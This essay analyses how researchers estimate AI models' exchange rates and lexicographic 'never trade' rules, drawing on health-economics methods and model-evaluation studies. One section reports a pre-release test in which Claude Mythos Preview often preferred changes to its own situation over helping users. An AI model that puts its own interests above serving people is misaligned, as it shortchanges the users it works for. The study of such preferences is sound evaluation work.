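This also happens in real comparisons between AI models. Of the six models that Cedro and colleagues tested, four began to accept the electric shock at rewards between €1 and €5, GPT-4o began at almost €150, and Mixtral always declined. The median price lies between €1 and €5 whatever price Mixtral is assigned, but the mean would be roughly €190 if Mixtral were assigned €1,000 and about €1,700 if it were assigned €10,000.

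A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is less sensitive but has the same flaw. With six models, every tenfold increase in the price assumed for Mixtral multiplies the geometric mean by 10^(1/6), or about 1.5, so the mean still grows without limit. Cedro and colleagues also give each model an average rank, which avoids this flaw because Mixtral comes last at any price above €1,000.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* deals with the problem by reporting medians. It fits weights for money, equality and the environment to the choices that three open-weight models made in games with a scripted partner. The sizes of the three weights add up to 1, and the exchange rate for the environment is

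rate = w(environment) / w(money)

A rate of 2 means one unit of environmental benefit is worth two tokens of game money. As the weight on money approaches zero, the rate grows without limit, and at zero it is not finite.

The study uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the observed choices. Its prior treats every combination of the three weights as equally likely. This implies a median rate of 1 and a probability of 1/(1 + r) that the rate exceeds r, so there is a 10% chance of a rate above 9 and a 1% chance of one above 99. The mean of this distribution is infinite, and it stays infinite after the update because noisy choices can make a near-zero weight on money very unlikely but can't rule it out. The researchers summarize exchange rates by posterior medians because the rates are "unbounded and skewed".

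The same prior builds View four into the analysis. It assigns zero probability to a weight of exactly zero, so the estimated rate can be very large but never infinite. For one persona, the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, which makes the intended rate infinite. The fitted environmental weight averaged 0.985 in a game about preventing a shared loss but 0.423 in a game about managing a shared resource. If all the remaining weight went to money, the rates would be about 66 and 0.7 tokens. The models may not have followed the instruction equally well in both games, but the rate is also very sensitive to the environmental weight when that weight is close to 1. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the rate.

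### What 0 of 20 can rule out

The bound on Model N's exchange rate comes with a bound on its behavior. If its chance of accepting $100,000 is p, the probability of 20 rejections in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

Any chance of acceptance above 13.9% would produce 20 straight rejections less than 5% of the time. At 50%, the chance that defines the exchange rate, this would happen about once in a million tests. The researcher can therefore be very confident that the exchange rate for this wording is above $100,000.

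The researcher can't be nearly as confident that Model N would never lie for $100,000. A model that accepted one offer in eight would still say "no" to all 20 offers about 7% of the time, and if it received thousands of such offers, it would tell hundreds of lies. Bringing the upper bound on the acceptance rate below 1% takes 299 runs without an acceptance. Refusals to answer also weaken the bound. If eight of the 20 replies were refusals and the researcher dropped them, only 12 "no" answers would remain and the bound would rise to 22%.

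If a larger donation never makes Model N less willing to lie, all 100 rejections count as evidence about $10, and the upper bound on its acceptance rate there is 3%. The rejections at smaller amounts don't tighten the 13.9% bound at $100,000, because a model could reject every small offer and still accept some large ones. Converting that bound into a dollar exchange rate would require a slope for how fast acceptance rises with the donation, which Model N's answers don't provide.

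### People who give up no years of life

Health economists have long dealt with people who never trade. In time trade-off questions, they ask how many years of life a person with a health condition would give up to live the rest in full health. If someone considers seven healthy years as good as ten years with the condition, the condition has a value of 7/10, or 0.7. If someone won't give up any time, it has a value of 1, as if it did no harm.

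Refusals to give up any time are common, but few people refuse in every question. In an online survey about mental health, *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members*, participants gave up no time in 12% of all responses. The figure was 20% for the side effects of medication and 5% for psychosis, and only five participants gave up no time in any scenario. *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities* found a similar pattern, with 97% of participants willing to trade time to avoid an acute stroke and 51% to avoid living with chronic acute coronary syndrome. This supports View four, because most people who refuse to trade years for a mild improvement will trade them for a bigger one. They are refusing the terms offered, not trading in general.

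The answers also depend on how the researcher asks. *Construct validity of the interview Time Trade-Off and computer Time Trade-Off* compared an interview with a computer version in 30 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Ten traded no years in the interview and eight traded none on the computer, but only six traded none in both. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* found fewer non-traders when people answered in terms of quality of life instead of length of life. It notes that refusing to trade may be a sincere preference or a protest against the exercise. Some people may mean their refusal literally. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* describes research in which people who strongly preferred to stay alive "at all costs" were reluctant to give up any years. That preference is closer to the fixed rules of View five.

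Assigning these people a number is as arbitrary as assigning one to Model N. *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble* gave a value of 0.95 to anyone who traded no time. For one condition, only 23.3% of caregivers were willing to trade, compared with 46.0% of other people. Changing that value to 1 would raise the caregivers' average by 0.038 and the other group's by 0.027, even though nobody's answer had changed.

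### Censored answers in the EQ-5D

The best-developed example of View four is the work on the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that rates people's health at one of five levels of difficulty in each of five areas, such as mobility and pain, giving 3,125 possible states. Health agencies need a value for each state to compare treatments. To produce these values, Devlin, Shah and colleagues asked 996 people in England ten time trade-off questions each (*Valuing health‐related quality of life*, 2017).

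Some states seem worse than death, so the question needs a way to record values below zero. When a participant preferred death to a state, the software added ten years of full health before the ten years in that state. The participant could then give up some or all of the added years to avoid the state. Giving up all ten meant that the participant would rather die at once than live ten healthy years followed by ten in that state, and it gave the state a value of −1, the lowest the test allowed. Participants gave up all ten years in 400 answers, or 4.0% of the total, and the interviewers did not ask how much more they would have given up.

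Feng, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, treated each of these answers as "−1 or lower". Participants could choose only values 0.05 apart, so the paper also treated ordinary answers as intervals, with an answer of 0.5 meaning a value between 0.475 and 0.525. These two treatments give the same two likelihood terms as in the lie example.

Feng and colleagues also censored answers at 0 and 1, for different reasons. Some participants gave 0 to several states, including the worst one. Feng and colleagues took this as reluctance to go below zero, so they read those answers as "0 or lower". They read answers of 1 as "1 or higher", although no state is better than full health, reasoning that a mistake can push a mild state's value down to 0.5 but can't push it above 1.

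| Treatment | Value of the worst health state |
|---|---|
| Censoring at −1, 0 and 1 | −0.285 |
| No censoring at 1 | −0.277 |
| No censoring at −1 | −0.217 |
| No censoring at 0 | −0.147 |
| No censoring | −0.110 |

Censoring at zero matters most but has the weakest evidence. The test stopped at −1, so participants who answered 0 could have chosen a lower value. The researchers inferred what these people meant from the pattern of their answers. An AI researcher would need a similar inference to claim that a model's true exchange rate is higher than the amount it chose, when it could have chosen a higher one.

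The study also shows that exclusion rules can easily remove the people View four is supposed to keep. Devlin and colleagues excluded 23 participants who gave all ten states the same value, because they judged such answers implausible for states that differ so much in severity. Someone who refused on principle to give up any time would value every state at 1 and be excluded under this rule. Devlin and colleagues also excluded another 61 participants who valued the worst state at least as highly as the mildest one. Including all 84 raises the worst state's value from −0.285 to −0.189.

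A censored fit can also produce an estimate outside the tested range. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L in Taiwan*, about 13% of the answers were at the limit of −1, and the chosen model gave predictions as low as −1.0259, just past that limit. Model N's exchange rate could be thousands of times the largest donation in the test, and the answers inside the range would be a much weaker guide to a rate that far outside it.

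### Points and pain

The best-known test of such trade-offs in language models is a game from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and get as many points as possible. Each number earned that many points, but 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain", rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each version 50 times. When the prompt didn't mention pain, all nine models picked 3 every time.

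On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ took the points when the pain was low and switched to avoiding the pain once it passed a threshold. The researchers calculated each threshold using the same ratio of intercept to slope that gives an exchange rate in money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched abruptly, and each extra unit of pain cut its odds of picking 3 by 94%.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity. On View four, their threshold lies below 1, the lowest intensity tested. Keeling and colleagues could have looked for it with a milder pain or a larger reward. Picking 3 earned only one point more than picking 2, so the result can't distinguish a model that would accept mild pain for ten extra points from one that would never accept pain at all. In a second version, where picking 2 brought pleasure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the points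 at every intensity. That scale already ended at the greatest pleasure imaginable, so they could have extended the test only by making the points less valuable.

On the verbal scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were unanimous at every level, so the researchers left it out of their regression plot. An interval likelihood can still include it, because the switch lies between two neighbouring labels. The interval method doesn't help with Command R+, which switched to avoiding pain as the descriptions grew worse, then went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating". A model that switches twice has no single exchange rate, so neither F(u) − F(l) nor 1 − F(c) describes it.

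Keeling and colleagues also counted refusals as failing to maximise points. Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time when the pain was "extremely intense" and picked 2 whenever it played, so the rule made no difference to its result. But if a model took the points whenever it played, and refused more often as the pain increased, counting its refusals this way would make it appear to have a threshold that was absent from its choices.

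All nine models are old, and later studies have extended the game more than they have repeated it. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reuses the pain and pleasure prompts to trace how one model reaches its decision internally. Mikaelson and colleagues extended the game to other threats and rewards, but left out cases where a model's choices never varied. View four would keep those cases as bounds on the exchange rate.

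### Welfare against helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic tested a trade-off with higher stakes in its pre-release work on Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers had interviewed the model about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, and asked what would improve each one. They then tested whether it would give up being helpful and avoiding harm, values Anthropic had tried to instil through training, in return for these changes. A model that put its own interests above those values would be a safety concern.

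Each question described two situations and asked which one the model would prefer. In one, Anthropic made a change that the model had suggested. In the other, Claude helped someone or refused a harmful request, at one of three levels:

| Level | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Saves a user several hours | Refuses to write an insulting message |
| Moderate | Greatly improves one person's life | Refuses to write a scam email that would take someone's savings |
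| High | Improves many people's lives | Refuses a request that would harm many people |

Claude Mythos Preview chose the change to its own situation over minor helpfulness 83% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Against minor harmlessness, it chose the change only 12% of the time, and the rates for all models were between 8% and 20%. The answers were fairly stable when the researchers asked the same question 30 times with different wordings and orders. Claude Mythos Preview's answer differed from its majority answer in 8% of cases.

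The framing of the question had a larger effect. The standard prompt said it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. Without that sentence, the model chose the change over minor helpfulness only 59% of the time. The system card gives the rate with the sentence as 83% in one place and 91% in another. Judging by the order of the other models' results, the 91% probably belongs to a version warning that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

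These are choice rates, not exchange rates, and the system card reports results only for the minor level. For helpfulness, the model usually preferred the change, so on average the switching point lies above several hours of a user's time. Results for the moderate and high levels could show where it lies. For harmlessness, the model usually preferred to avoid even an insult, so the switching point lies below the smallest harm in the test. Finding it would require testing smaller harms or more valuable changes.

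The 12% also doesn't show whether there is any harm that Claude Mythos Preview would never accept, because it is an average over many suggested changes. The model might accept an insult to a user one time in eight for each change, or nearly always for a few changes and never for the rest. The averages against minor helpfulness ranged from 23% for ending conversations to 88% for forming lasting relationships with users. A separate count for each change, with its own upper bound where the count is zero, would show which values the model never gave up during the test.

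### When a model ignores the price

View four assumes that a model which never switches still takes the amount into account. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, describe a case where this looks doubtful. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes, at ten annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. A model's willingness to pay was the first tax at which fewer than half of its votes were "yes". If the share of "yes" votes never fell below half, they recorded the amount only as above $3,000. They did not score comparisons in which both amounts were above $3,000, because they could not show which was larger. They also fitted logit curves and marked any estimate above $3,000.

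Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" in all 600 runs of the first round, when the household's income was $75,000. View four implies that it would be willing to pay more than $3,000 a year. But when Alexander and Kling asked directly for the highest acceptable tax in an earlier round, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household earned $100,000. GPT-4o mini voted "yes" 87% of the time at $3,000, but gave answers between $400 and $1,200 when asked directly.

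The direct answers aren't a perfect standard either, since letting Haiku reason before it named a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8. Still, none of the median answers came near $3,000, so the lower bound from the votes may be wrong as well as vague. Alexander and Kling suggest that a habit of answering "yes" could explain the flat curves, and plan to test this by reversing the order of "yes" and "no". A similar check for Model N would reword the offer so that "yes" means telling the truth and "no" means telling the lie. If Model N still answered "no" every time, its 0 out of 20 would reflect a preference for the word "no" rather than a high price for lying.

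*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found the same difficulty in a bargaining game. Three of its twelve models had no threshold for rejecting offers. One accepted every offer, including 10 points in games where rejecting would have earned it a guaranteed 40. Treating that model's threshold as a value below the smallest offer would attribute to it a strong preference for accepting, when it seems to have ignored the payoffs. In the study, a threshold counts as evidence of a preference only if it moves when the incentives change. A researcher could apply the same standard to Model N by varying the lie as well as the donation. If the model would tell a harmless lie about a surprise party for a $100 donation but would not lie about a medical result for $100,000, its answers depend on what is at stake, and it is more reasonable to infer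 that its price for the serious lie is above $100,000.

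## View five: treat never trading as a rule that allows no trade-offs

On view five, Model N may turn down every donation because it doesn't weigh donations against lies at all. In that case there is no exchange rate, so it would be wrong to report one as "above $100,000". People talk about some of their own commitments this way. A judge who refuses bribes usually means that she would refuse a bribe of any size.

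Unlike View four, View five predicts that no donation outside the tested range will get Model N to lie, although something else might, such as an argument that the statement isn't really a lie.

### Lexicographic preference

The best-known rule of this kind is the lexicographic rule, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The first letter decides, and the second letter matters only if the first is the same. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, give the example of a traveller who cares first about the airline and then about the time of day. This traveller prefers any KLM flight to any LAN flight, and looks at the departure time only if both flights are with the same airline. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the attributes in order of importance, option α beats option β when there is a position i such that

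α(Yⱼ) = β(Yⱼ) for every j < i, and α(Yᵢ) is better than β(Yᵢ)

In the lie example, the chooser prefers telling the truth with no donation to lying for a donation of any size, but it takes the larger donation when both options are truthful.

In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) distinguish a lexicographic preference from a dominant one, where the chooser cares about only one attribute. Both would produce Model N's row of zeros, but a researcher can tell them apart by offering a choice between two truthful statements, one of which also brings a $1,000 donation. A lexicographic chooser takes the donation, while a chooser with a dominant preference for honesty is indifferent. If Model N were indifferent, its zeros would reflect its lack of interest in charity as much as its honesty.

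The lexicographic rule looks least reasonable when the options are nearly equal on the leading attribute. A strict chooser would give up a huge donation to avoid a lie that is only a tiny bit more serious than another. Amos Tversky's lexicographic semiorder of 1969 softens this by ignoring differences below a threshold ε. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) writes the rule as

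choose L over R if x(L) − x(R) > ε

where x is the level of the highest-ranked attribute on which the options differ by more than the threshold. If no difference is large enough, the choice is random.

A semiorder can produce circular choices. Suppose a model chooses the less serious lie when two lies differ by at least 2 points in seriousness, and otherwise chooses the larger donation. Offer A is a lie of seriousness 1 for $10, B is seriousness 2 for $100, and C is seriousness 3 for $1,000. The model chooses B over A and C over B for the larger donation, but A over C because those lies differ by 2 points. No set of utilities fits these choices. Tversky found such circles in people's choices between gambles, though Goswami and colleagues note that more recent experiments do not conclusively support them.

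### Debreu's result

In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic preference over two continuous goods. To see why, suppose a model ranks options first by the risk that its statement will mislead someone, which can be any number between 0 and 1, and then by the donation. Suppose also that a utility function U represents this ranking.

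1. At any risk r, a donation of $1 is better than nothing, so U(r, $1) is higher than U(r, $0). There is a gap between the two values.
2. Every gap on the number line contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers.
3. A lower risk beats a higher one whatever the donation, so the gaps for two different risks can't overlap. Each risk therefore needs a fraction of its own.
4. There are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

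This sounds like a serious problem for anyone who fits utilities to a model's answers, but it has little force in an actual experiment. A test uses a finite list of options, and a complete and transitive ranking of such a list always has a utility function, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, point out when they set up their own test. Even an unlimited range of donations doesn't cause trouble as long as lies come in whole numbers. For n lies and a donation of x dollars, the function

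U = −n + x/(1 + x)

ranks every combination lexicographically, because the second term gets close to 1 but never reaches it. One more lie always costs more than any donation can add.

Model N could therefore have an ordinary utility function and still have no exchange rate, if its utility for money levels off. The curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, a·ln N + b, rises without limit when its slope is positive, so fitting it assumes that enough money would make up for any lie. A researcher who wants to leave that question open needs a curve that can level off.

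### Other rules without trade-offs

Tversky's elimination by aspects, from 1972, adds chance to the process. The chooser picks one feature at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This continues until one option remains. With two options, the formula is

P(A over B) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]

where w(A) is the total weight of the features that A has and B lacks.

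Suppose honesty has a weight of 4, and a donation has one feature of weight 1 for each of the lie test's five amounts that it reaches. The chance of accepting is then 20% at $10, 33% at $100, 43% at $1,000, 50% at $10,000 and 56% at $100,000. A researcher would report an exchange rate of about $10,000, although the model based each choice on a single feature without weighing it against anything. A smooth acceptance curve is therefore weaker evidence of trade-offs than it seems.

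Joffre Swait's cutoff model of 2001 allows trade-offs up to a limit and penalizes options that go beyond it. Applied to the lie question, it gives

V(accept) = a + b·log₁₀ x − w·max(0, s − c)

where s is the seriousness of the lie, c is the most serious lie the model tolerates, and w is the penalty per point above that. Below the cutoff the model trades normally. Above it, each extra point of seriousness multiplies the exchange rate by 10^(w/b). If b is 2 and w is 10, that is a factor of 100,000. An infinite penalty turns the cutoff into an absolute rule, so the formula covers both View four and View five.

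Timothy Gilbride and Greg Allenby's model of 2004 has two stages. A conjunctive screen removes every option that fails any of the chooser's minimum standards, while a disjunctive screen keeps an option that meets at least one. The chooser then compares the survivors in the usual way. In logit form, the probability of a surviving option A is

P(A) = exp(V(A)) / Σ exp(V(k))

where the sum runs over the survivors only, and every other option has a probability of zero. In their study of camera choices, 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute.

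Screening also accounts for refusals. If a model is asked to choose between two harmful tasks and both fail its screen, it has no options left, so it refuses. A small improvement to one task wouldn't make the model more willing to pick it unless the task then met the minimum standard. In View two's logit formula, by contrast, every improvement makes a refusal slightly less likely.

In 2007, Rajeev Kohli and Kamel Jedidi studied the reverse problem of inferring a lexicographic rule from a person's choices between pairs of options. For simple comparisons, a method related to the greedy algorithm that Wilson and George study can quickly check whether any such rule fits. The researcher looks for an attribute that never favors the rejected option, puts it first, sets aside the comparisons it decides, and repeats the search with the rest. If some comparisons remain and every attribute favors the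 rejected option in at least one of them, no lexicographic rule fits all the answers. Kohli and Jedidi found that about two-thirds of the people in their study of personal computers followed some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five followed the standard kind.

### A mixture of rule-followers and traders

A researcher doesn't need to decide in advance who follows a rule. A latent-class mixture assumes that a share π of choosers follow it and the rest trade. For a chooser who gives the answers y₁, y₂ and so on, the likelihood is

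L = π·Π P_rule(y) + (1 − π)·Π P_trade(y)

where Π means multiplying over all the answers. P_trade comes from a logit curve. P_rule is 1 − α/2 for an answer that agrees with the rule and α/2 for one that doesn't, where α is the chance of a random reply. Without this allowance, a single slip would give the rule a likelihood of zero. After the fit, the probability that this particular chooser follows the rule is

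π·Π P_rule(y) / L

A researcher could apply this to an AI model by treating each wording of the lie question as a chooser and asking it once at each of the five donations. Suppose π is 20%, α is 2%, and one wording gets five "no" answers. Under the rule, five "no" answers have a probability of 0.95. If the trading wordings all follow Model T's curve, the probability under trading is only 0.0009, so the chance that this wording follows the rule rises from 20% to 99.6%. But if the trading wordings have a midpoint of $1 million, the probability under trading is 0.86, and the chance rises only to 22%. The mixture can separate the two groups only if trading wordings would usually have switched within the tested range.

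Ardeshiri and colleagues used a mixture of this kind for the Shiraz heritage survey, but with no allowance for slips. They found that some people accepted or rejected every levy, while another 36.8% of the sample never paid for religious sites but made trade-offs about gardens and historical sites. Only 19.2% traded on everything. A language model could similarly trade freely between money, time and comfort but never accept a lie, and labelling the whole model a trader or a non-trader would hide this.

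### Should researchers delete people who never trade?

Some health economists have deleted respondents whose answers look lexicographic. They reason that willingness to pay is a rate of exchange, and someone who makes no exchanges doesn't have one. If these respondents stay in an ordinary logit model, the model fits them with the same kind of coefficients as everyone else, which can distort the results for the people who do trade.

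In 2006, Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere argued against deleting such answers. They said that deletion can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power, and that random utility models may be able to handle these answers anyway. They also questioned whether many of the answers that researchers call irrational really are. Goswami and colleagues also doubt that deletion is desirable, and suggest studying the deleted answers to see what kind of preference produced them.

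Danny Campbell, George Hutchinson and Riccardo Scarpa kept these respondents and changed the model instead. In their 2006 study of landscape improvements in rural Ireland, many people chose based only on the attribute or attributes they considered most important. Estimates of each person's willingness to pay depended on whether the model accounted for this, and Campbell and colleagues concluded that ignoring it biases the results.

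It can be hard to tell who belongs in this group. Stephane Hess, John Rose and John Polak (2010) separated non-trading, such as always picking the car over the train, from lexicographic answers, such as always picking the cheapest option. Either pattern could come from a firm rule, boredom, a protest or a survey whose offers were too small to change anyone's choice. Ordinary trading can look the same in a short survey. Someone who picks the cheaper option nine times out of ten has a 53% chance of picking it in all six questions of a six-question survey.

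The case against deletion seems even stronger for AI models. The goods that a model never trades are often the ones a safety researcher most wants to know about, and if they are deleted, the remaining exchange rates make the model look more willing to trade than it is.

### Do models rank patients lexicographically?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* reports the clearest apparent case of lexicographic choice by language models. Besides the scenarios where models could flip a coin, it includes a ranking experiment with eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problems or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people with those of several language models, each of which went through all 28 possible pairs of profiles 30 times. They calculated how often each profile was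 chosen across its seven pairings.

People and models agreed on the best two and the worst two profiles. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but could still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had cancer. Dickerson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 consistently favoured the younger patient whatever the other attributes, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. They say this closely resembles lexicographic ordering.

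Readers can use the published win rates to check how strict the rules were. The table lists the profiles in each model's order of preference, next to the win rates that a lexicographic rule without exceptions would produce.

| Rank of profile | Strict rule | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 85% | 76% | 85% |
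| 3 | 71% | 72% | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| 4 | 57% | 53% | 54% | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 43% | 47% | 47% | 49% | 43% |
| 6 | 29% | 31% | 31% | 27% | 34% |
| 7 | 14% | 16% | 15% | 23% | 11% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 7% |
| Contests that went against the leading attribute | 0% | about 4% | about 3% | about 7% | about 4% |

"Always" is therefore an exaggeration. In both DeepSeek models, the fifth profile is the old, healthy, light drinker. It won 47% of its contests and could have won at most 43% without beating a younger patient, so it must have beaten a younger patient at least once. Gemini's supposed rule depends on a gap of one percentage point between the fourth profile, an old light drinker with cancer, and the fifth, a young and healthy heavy drinker.

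A few exceptions wouldn't refute a lexicographic rule if they were random mistakes, but Gemini's exceptions don't fit that pattern. If Gemini considered only drinking and made random mistakes 7% of the time, the young, healthy, light drinker should have lost about eight of its 120 contests against heavy drinkers. Its win rate was 100% after rounding, which allows for one loss at most. The exceptions must therefore be concentrated among the other profiles, as they would be if age and health sometimes outweighed drinking. This evidence is limited because the models could see their earlier answers, so the 28 choices in a run weren't independent.

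The apparent rules also change with the setup. Gemini no longer put drinking strictly first when the researchers set the temperature to 0 or 2. Without a record of its earlier answers, Llama stopped giving priority to drinking. Given a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, it chose whichever was labelled Patient A. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had favoured light drinkers in the original setup, switched to a lexicographic preference for younger patients. A model that is shown its previous choices may repeat their pattern, so the conversation itself could have produced some of the rules.

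The comparison with people has a separate problem, because the human results are averages over 289 individuals. Suppose 60% of people always put age first and 40% always put drinking first. Young heavy drinkers would then beat old light drinkers 60% of the time, which would look like a compromise even though nobody made a trade-off.

### Weights of 4, 2 and 1

Even if the models had never made an exception, the experiment couldn't have shown that they followed a lexicographic rule. Suppose a model gives a patient 4 points for being young, 2 for drinking lightly and 1 for being healthy, and chooses the patient with more points.

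| Profile | Points |
|---|---|
| Young, light drinker, healthy | 7 |
| Young, light drinker, cancer | 6 |
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 5 |
| Young, heavy drinker, cancer | 4 |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 3 |
| Old, light drinker, cancer | 2 |
| Old, heavy drinker, healthy | 1 |
| Old, heavy drinker, cancer | 0 |

This is the same order that a lexicographic rule produces when age comes first, drinking second and health third. The model always adds up all three attributes, but drinking and health are worth only 3 points together, which can't make up for the 4 points for youth. Any weights would work if the first is larger than the other two combined and the second is larger than the third. Kohli and Jedidi worked out the general conditions under which an additive utility function matches a lexicographic rule.

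Adding more attributes doesn't rule out the additive explanation, because weights of 8, 16 and so on can always extend the pattern, but it makes that explanation less natural. With ten two-valued attributes, the most important one would need to outweigh the other nine combined.

A better design would vary the size of the differences. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a lexicographic rule called Take The Best, in which only the direction of the deciding difference counts, not its size. A researcher could therefore compare patients whose ages differ by one, five or forty years, and vary the gap in drinking separately. The table shows the smallest age advantage at which a heavier drinker would get the kidney under each of three invented rules.

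| Extra drinks a day | Additive: each drink offsets 3 years | Semiorder: ignores gaps under 5 years | Strict lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just over 3 years | 5 years | any |
| 3 | just over 9 years | 5 years | any |
| 5 | just over 15 years | 5 years | any |

If the required age advantage grows with the gap in drinking, the model is trading one against the other. If it stays at five years, the model has a threshold. If a single day is always enough, the model is behaving lexicographically. An additive rule with an extremely high weight on age could still look like a strict rule, but the design would limit how much age the model could be giving up per drink. The original experiment had only one age gap, 40 years, and one gap in drinking.

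The same approach could work for Model N. The researcher could compare lies that differ slightly in seriousness and attach a large donation to the worse one, instead of offering more money for one lie. Under a strict rule that puts seriousness first, the model would reject the donation however small the difference, while under a semiorder it would accept the donation once the lies were similar enough.

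### Other evidence from language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted elimination by aspects, cutoffs or a mixture of lexicographic and trading choosers to a language model's answers. Several studies from those years do have relevant results, most of which are compatible with trade-offs.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested AI shopping agents and suggests that they use "hierarchical decision rules". Price could decide the choice almost every time when two products had the same customer rating, and it had a somewhat weaker but still strong effect when the ratings differed. A strict rule that put ratings first would make price irrelevant whenever the ratings differed, so the agents weren't following one. An ordinary logit model also predicts the weaker effect. Suppose a lower price is worth 2 units of utility. With equal ratings, it raises the chance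 of choosing a product from 50% to 88%. If the product's rating puts it 3 units behind, the same discount raises the chance from 5% to 27%. A semiorder that ignores small differences in ratings is another possibility.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four families of models to choose between drugs, policies or software, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. Every pair involved a conflict between attributes. An additive logit model predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, and a version with equal weights was 11% less accurate. The difference shows that some attributes mattered more than others, but not whether the models traded them off, because an additive model can also reproduce a lexicographic rule, for example with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1. A researcher could check for such a rule by testing whether each coefficient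 is more than twice the sum of all the smaller ones.

Asking the models whether they follow a rule is unlikely to help much. When Freedman and Toni had them name the most important attribute in each choice, their answer matched the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61% of the time. High accuracy in a utility fit doesn't show whether a model follows a rule either. The fits in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, but a chooser with a fixed lexicographic ranking of the same outcomes would be at least as easy to predict.

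The most direct test of fixed rankings found them fragile. Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or physical care, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented the pairs in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. In 60% of the sets, the principles could be ranked so that the model favoured the higher-ranked of any two at least half the time. Only eight sets (13%) met a stricter standard of 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

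If a model ranked the principles lexicographically, it would favour the same principle however severe the violations were and whichever story came first. But reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the results, the instability disappeared and four of the five models seemed to share a moral hierarchy, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For three of them, this ranking matched none of the individual sets. A researcher looking for an absolute rule should therefore test for it within each wording and order before combining the answers.

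## Do forced answers show the same preferences as free ones?

A forced choice makes a model pick A or B. A freer format also lets it say "no preference", reject both options or answer in its own words. If both formats reflect the same preferences, the freer format should mostly remove close choices. Pairs that the model had split 11 to 9 would become neutral, pairs that it had split 20 to 0 would not change, and the rankings and exchange rates would stay roughly the same but be based on fewer answers. If forcing an answer creates the preference, the freer format should also remove or reverse lopsided choices, and the rankings and exchange rates should change or disappear.

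### "No preference" between countries

The best-known test revisits the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) took the 11 countries from that analysis and asked GPT-4o about every pair in both orders, three times each. They kept the original question about which state of the world it would prefer, but always compared one life with one life. On a four-point scale, GPT-4o had to lean at least slightly towards one person, and its average ratings ranked the countries. When the scale had a fifth, middle option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

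All 330 answers were neutral, so the average chance of any other answer is below about 1%. Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these result largely from the question format. They present the experiment as a warning that a researcher could easily manipulate an evaluation.

The result is a problem for the simplest defence of forced choice. If one Japanese life were worth 10 American lives to GPT-4o, it should clearly prefer the Japanese life when choosing between one of each, and adding a neutral option should not have removed that preference. The hierarchy from the four-point scale is also weaker evidence than an exchange rate. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of fitting curves to different numbers of lives, and their scale has no rating between 0.33 and 0.67, so even a very slight preference is scored clearly away from the midpoint.

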